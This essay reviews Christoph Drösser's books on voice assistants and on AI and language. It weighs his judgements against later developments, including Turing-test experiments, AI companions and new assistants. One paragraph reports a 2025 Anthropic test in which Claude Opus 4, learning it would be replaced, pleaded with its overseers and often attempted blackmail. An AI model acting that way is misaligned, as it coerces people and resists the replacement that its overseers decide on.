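There is a good case for voice assistants that are plain tools. In *Talk with the Bots*, Thorsten Büchner and Imke Troltenier describe how voice assistants support blind and visually impaired people, and almost none of that help depends on the device having a character. In the same volume, Claudia Paganini asks whether a chatbot can lie and concludes, with some reservations, that it can. People who regard the assistant as a tool will then ask who wrote the lie, whereas those who regard it as a partner may blame the assistant itself.

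### An avatar of the dead

Drösser's closing fantasy of talking to a dead relative's avatar already had a close precedent. In 2016 the software entrepreneur Eugenia Kuyda released a chatbot built from the text messages of her friend Roman Mazurenko, who had died the year before. Such a program writes new sentences in the dead person's style, so it will sooner or later express an opinion that the person never held and can no longer object to.

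The other risks also combine in a scenario that the Cambridge researchers Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska imagined in 2024. A company lets a woman talk to a copy of her grandmother and then has the copy recommend a food delivery service. The woman would find it hard to ignore an advertisement in her grandmother's voice.

### Whose interests?

The grandmother's copy has nothing to gain from the sale. Drösser made the same point about AI in general when Hoffmann interviewed him: "The AI itself has no interests; it works according to a certain metric." He said the technology was therefore not the problem. He was talking about newspapers that use a program to predict an article's clicks before publication or to choose what each reader sees. He found it ethically questionable if his paper came to look like a Facebook feed.

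Erxleben also lists manipulation by machines among the book's warnings. On this view, the manipulation is done by whoever sets the machine's metric. The other dangers also come from people, such as a propagandist using a text generator or the company behind a charming smart speaker. Bias fits this view less well, because a model picks it up from its training texts even if its developers don't want it to. Hoffmann quotes Drösser as writing in the book that AI systems often "perpetuate social prejudices and abuses", and that language technology is no exception.

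Drösser does not mention machines that act against their makers' wishes in the preface, the opening pages or his English report on the book. His remark about metrics does not rule out such machines, because a program without interests of its own can still optimise a badly chosen metric and produce a result its makers never wanted. A feed that maximises clicks by making its readers angry is a modest example.

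## How the book was received and how its judgements have held up

Christian Erxleben, then editor-in-chief of Basic Thinking, reviewed the book for the site in March 2021. He began by observing that assistants and bots are part of everyday life, yet very few users understand how they work. He praised Drösser for explaining complicated systems clearly without becoming flippant, and found more facts in the book's 146 pages than in much thicker volumes. He also stressed that the book shows readers where the machines fail and does not glorify technology. He thought its criticism of manipulation and of the two dominant companies put technical progress "in the right light". He recommended the book to beginners without reservation.

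Erxleben points out no mistakes and disagrees with nothing in the book. He had previously run the site's social media desk, so he was better placed to judge whether a newcomer could follow the book than whether a linguist would accept it.

There is little other record of how the book was received. Hoffmann's article in *Jungle World* quotes it but is about robot journalism. The notice that Drösser wrote for American colleagues appeared in a column that invites "shameless self-promotion" from authors. None of this shows how many people bought the book or what they took from it.

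### A second book, after ChatGPT

Drösser returned to the subject in *Was macht KI mit unserer Sprache?* (2024) ("What Is AI Doing to Our Language?"), also published by Dudenverlag. OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and he writes that most people had never heard of the technology before that day. He opens with nearly the same warning as in 2020, advising readers to hurry because the book could be out of date tomorrow. But he asks a narrower question, namely how the new programs affect the way people use language, and he expressly leaves aside regulation, oversight of the AI companies and copyright. The second book therefore offers no remedy for the market power that Erxleben was glad to see criticised in the first.

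ChatGPT wrote the summary at the head of each chapter, so these summaries are not evidence of Drösser's own views. He printed them unedited in a separate typeface, though he sometimes had the program generate a new version. In the summary of the last chapter, ChatGPT wrote that real innovation remains foreign to machines, which conflicts with Drösser's warning in the introduction against claiming that language models will never have a particular linguistic ability.

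That warning is the clearest change since 2020, when he wrote that neural networks were increasingly running into limits. He backs it with a line from the philosopher Sibylle Krämer, "Today's errors are tomorrow's advances", and his history chapter includes a "never" that proved wrong, Descartes's 1637 claim that machines would never be able to use words as people do to share their thoughts. Diderot later remarked that he would call a parrot a thinking being if it had an answer to everything. For Drösser, ChatGPT is that parrot, with answers that are sometimes right, sometimes wrong, sometimes original and sometimes dull. But he doesn't follow Diderot in calling it a thinking being. He calls such programs "soulless algorithms", while admitting that people feel an uncanny closeness when addressed by them in well-formed sentences.

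Drösser also gave ChatGPT the questions from a large, representative mathematics test that he had helped to develop for *Die Zeit*, and it did better than 92% of Germans. Most of the questions were word problems, which require the solver to find the mathematical core of a sometimes complicated description before calculating. ChatGPT could even read a chart and answer questions about the price of gold over time. Drösser adds that language models still made "dumb" mistakes in plain arithmetic. A pocket calculator, by contrast, never gets a sum wrong but cannot solve word problems. ChatGPT's results are hard to reconcile with the idea that such programs merely handle the surface of a text.

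### Can a chatbot promise anything?

However perfect the models' writing becomes, Drösser will not equate it with human writing. People start from vague, unspoken thoughts and work to put them into words, and he holds that the models have no such thoughts. He also draws on the British philosopher John Austin, who coined the term "speech act" for an utterance that does something. A registrar performs one by declaring a couple married, which changes their legal status, and so does a wife who shouts "I'm leaving you!" Drösser links such acts to intentions, and he thinks a language model has only one, to continue the user's text word by word.

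Drösser cites Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, in support. Dietterich wrote that a model does not try to inform, persuade, warn or befriend anyone, that it cannot promise or negotiate, and that it has no duty to be truthful. He was replying to an essay by the linguist Christopher Potts, whom Drösser places at the University of Massachusetts, although Potts had long since moved to Stanford. Potts conceded that the models of the time had no intentions but did not rule them out for later ones. He predicted that within 50 years a model threatened with shutdown would beg its human minder to keep it running, and that the plea would seem genuine and not like a programmed trick.

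Drösser declines to speculate so far ahead, but a similar scene came far sooner. In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic described tests in which its model Claude Opus 4 worked as an assistant at an invented firm and learned from emails that another model would soon replace it. It tended to send pleas to the people in charge, and when the test left it few other options, it often tried blackmail. The testers had designed the scenario to provoke such behaviour, and the model had been trained on many stories about machines that fear being switched off. The pleas therefore do not show whether it wanted anything, though nobody had programmed them as a trick.

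Dietterich's denial that a model tries to help fits GPT-3 better than ChatGPT. OpenAI trained ChatGPT further on people's ratings of its answers, and people gave higher ratings to answers they found helpful. ChatGPT still writes one word after another, but "continuing the text" leaves out what its developers trained it to achieve. His view of promises is easier to defend, because somebody has to answer for a promise. In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website told a bereaved passenger that he could claim a reduced fare after his flight, which the airline's rules did not allow. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in February 2024 and ordered the airline to pay. The chatbot's statement had consequences, as a speech act does, but the airline was responsible for honouring it.

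Drösser notes that ChatGPT can express intentions it does not have, which makes this awkward for users. When someone asks how it is, it replies that it is fine, and he wonders whether being unwell would mean an overloaded server or a few blown fuses. The linguists Ekkehard Felder and Marcel Kückelhaus examined this kind of language in conversations with ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. They explain in Heidelberg University's *In Conversation* (2025) that the models use particular linguistic strategies that make them appear to be conscious, living partners. In 2020 Drösser traced much of that impression to jokes that designers had written in advance, but it now also comes from sentences the models generate.

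### Do words need the world?

According to Drösser, Potts was really arguing against the claim that language models have syntax but no semantics, a descendant of Searle's Chinese room argument. On this view, a model learns to manipulate words but nothing connects them to reality, whereas a child links each utterance to an object or an event. Proponents conclude that without this connection, AI models will never be our equals. Drösser reports this in the subjunctive that German uses for other people's claims, and in his introduction he warns against this kind of "never".

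The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the argument with a memorable story in 2020. A clever octopus taps the cable between two islands and listens to two castaways exchanging messages. It learns to predict their replies so well that it cuts the cable and poses as one of them. Then the other castaway writes that an angry bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, so it has nothing useful to send back.

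A present-day chatbot would give her sensible advice, because its training texts, unlike the castaways' small talk, contain a great deal about bears. It would only be passing on what people who have met bears wrote, but most people's knowledge of bears also comes from such accounts.

Text also contains more information about the world than the argument allows. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark fed place names into Llama 2, a text-only model from Meta, and found that a simple linear formula could recover each place's approximate latitude and longitude from the activity inside the network. Developers now also train many chatbots on pictures and sound, and in Drösser's own test ChatGPT read a chart. The argument still works against the view that models learn language the way children do, but it has become a weak reason to think they could never grasp what words are about.

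### From the parade ground to conversation

Drösser compared requests to an assistant with orders on a parade ground, but added that this was the case "at the moment". Amazon and Apple have since rebuilt his two main examples, Alexa and Siri, around language models. OpenAI had given ChatGPT a voice before that, in September 2023. Amazon presented its new assistant, Alexa+, in February 2025 after several delays, according to Neowin's *Amazon takes on ChatGPT as Alexa+ rolls out to all U.S. users*. It runs on Amazon's own Nova models and a model from Anthropic. Everyone in the United States could use it from 4 February 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Expands Alexa+ AI Assistant to All US Users After Yearlong Rollout* (2026).

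Amazon released an early-access version of Alexa+ in Germany in May 2026. According to *Alexa+ jetzt auch in Deutschland* (2026), users can phrase requests more freely, change the subject and talk for longer without constantly repeating the wake word. They can also start a conversation on a speaker and continue it in the app. Amazon advertises that people can speak to Alexa+ in "half-formed thoughts" and have it make reservations or find and buy almost anything online.

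Apple announced a rebuilt assistant, Siri AI, in June 2026 and scheduled it for the autumn. Brome (2026), in *iOS 27 Intros Siri AI*, explains that it handles requests with several steps and has an app that keeps a history of conversations. It takes account of messages, calendar entries and what is on the screen. On some iPhones, owners can adjust how expressive the voice sounds. Two writers who used the test version for a month were enthusiastic. Christoffel (2026) titled his article *iOS 27’s new Siri delivers in every single way I’d hoped for*, and Viticci (2026), in *Siri AI and Apple’s Trickle-Up Strategy*, expected Siri's new chatbot abilities to become a serious threat to OpenAI. Both write for sites devoted to Apple products, so they were a friendly audience.

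Habits have changed less than the technology. According to Amazon, as reported by Neowin, early users kept making their familiar everyday requests but also moved from "short, formulaic commands to deeper conversations". Many German households have not had the chance to change. Hüber reports in *Alexa+ im Browser* that Alexa+ was still in early access in Germany on 10 November 2026. If *Gemini-Powered Siri* (Pritchard, 2026) is right that the EU is excluded from Siri AI, German iPhone owners still have the old Siri. The parade-ground comparison therefore still fits how people talk to assistants in many German kitchens, but it no longer fits what assistants can do, as Drösser had expected.

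The new Siri is also relevant to the "duopoly" of Amazon and Google, to which Apple used to be the obvious exception. Bhatia (2026) reports in *Siri's biggest upgrade in years comes with help from Gemini* that Apple's new assistant relies on models powered by Google's Gemini. Google's technology is therefore now used in the assistants on both main kinds of smartphone.

### Turing's 30 percent

In the book's 2020 preface, Drösser expected machines to pass the Turing test soon. In 2024 he described the test as a five-minute chat with a hidden partner, in which a program is supposed to count as intelligent if it deceives people in at least 30% of cases.

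The pass mark in Drösser's version of Turing's test comes from Turing's forecast of how well machines would do by around the year 2000. Turing's own standard was whether a machine would mislead interrogators as often as the man in the original game. Drösser's version, which he calls simplified, also leaves out the second, human partner. That partner makes the game harder for the machine because the interrogator can compare the two.

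The error matters because another program exceeded the 30% threshold eight years before ChatGPT. At the Royal Society in London in 2014, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine and fooled a third of the judges. The organisers announced that it had passed the Turing test, but many researchers dismissed the claim because the boy's age and foreign English excused most of his odd answers. Goostman passed by the rule in Drösser's second book, yet Drösser writes on the same page that no program before ChatGPT had the slightest chance.

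Drösser then played the game with ChatGPT. It claimed to have had a croissant and a coffee for breakfast, but kept adding that it was really a computer program. When he asked for 634 times 226, it gave the correct answer, 143,284, and he teased it for being rather quick for a human. He found the dialogue quite fluent once the disclaimers were removed. ChatGPT was recognisable as a machine mostly because of the manner its developers had trained into it.

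Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, tested that manner in 2025, in an experiment with all three players. Each interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a program simultaneously for five minutes, then decided which was the human. Jones and Bergen told some of the models to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time with these instructions and 36% of the time without them. With the same instructions, they chose Meta's Llama 3.1 56% of the time, which is close to chance.

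GPT-4.5 therefore exceeded Turing's actual standard, and the preface's prediction came true within five years. But the same experiment also gives reason to doubt the test. ELIZA, the keyword program from the 1960s, scored 23%, slightly ahead of the 21% for GPT-4o, a far more capable model that had not been given a persona. Curt replies could seem human because people had come to associate chattiness and helpfulness with machines.

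### Love stories

Drösser's view in 2020 that real love stories between people and machines were "still material for science fiction" was already doubtful. In 2017 Eugenia Kuyda, who had made the chatbot of her dead friend, launched Replika, an app that gives each user an artificial companion. In 2018 Akihiko Kondo, a school administrator in Japan, held a wedding with the virtual singer Hatsune Miku, whose hologram spoke to him from a device at home. Such cases were rare enough to look like curiosities. But when Replika's makers abruptly removed erotic conversation in February 2023, many users grieved as if they had lost a partner.

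Surveys from 2025 suggest that the market for AI companions has grown well beyond a curiosity. In a survey of about 3,000 American adults by the Wheatley Institute of Brigham Young University, 19% had ever chatted with a program designed to simulate a romantic partner. Among adults up to age 30, 31% of men and 23% of women had done so. These figures don't distinguish people who only tried such a program from those who fell in love with one. In a survey of 1,060 American teenagers by the advocacy group Common Sense Media, 72% had used an AI companion at least once, but only 8% used one for romance or flirting.

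Better evidence of love comes from people who describe it. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed 1,506 popular posts from a Reddit forum for people with AI partners. In about 10% of the posts, the relationship had begun unintentionally while the person was using a chatbot for something else, and in 6.5% the person had sought one out. The forum attracts people who are committed to these relationships, so its posts can't be used to estimate how common they are. But the posts do blur the choice between partner and tool in Drösser's last chapter, because some of these people began by using a chatbot as a tool and came to see it as a partner. If he is right about intentions, the love is one-sided, unlike in *Her*.

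### Were the networks running into limits?

Drösser wrote that neural networks were increasingly running into limits, but the opening chapter does not specify which ones. If he meant that predicting the next word would not be enough, he was partly right, as were GPT-3's developers, who suggested adding human judgements and images. The industry has since added both and has begun to train models by rewarding correct solutions to problems in mathematics and programming.

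The remark failed as a forecast that progress would slow down. The research organisation METR estimates the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that a model can complete in half of its attempts. It defines length as the time a skilled person would need. In March 2025 METR put GPT-2 at about two seconds and GPT-3, the best model when Drösser was writing, at about nine. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the newest model in the comparison, reached about an hour, roughly 400 times as long as GPT-3. Between 2019 and March 2025 the length doubled every seven months on average, and it has not levelled off since.

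Programming and conversation are different skills, but the same models do both. Right after his sentence about limits, Drösser wrote that he expected the technique to achieve more, and that expectation has held up much better than the sentence before it.
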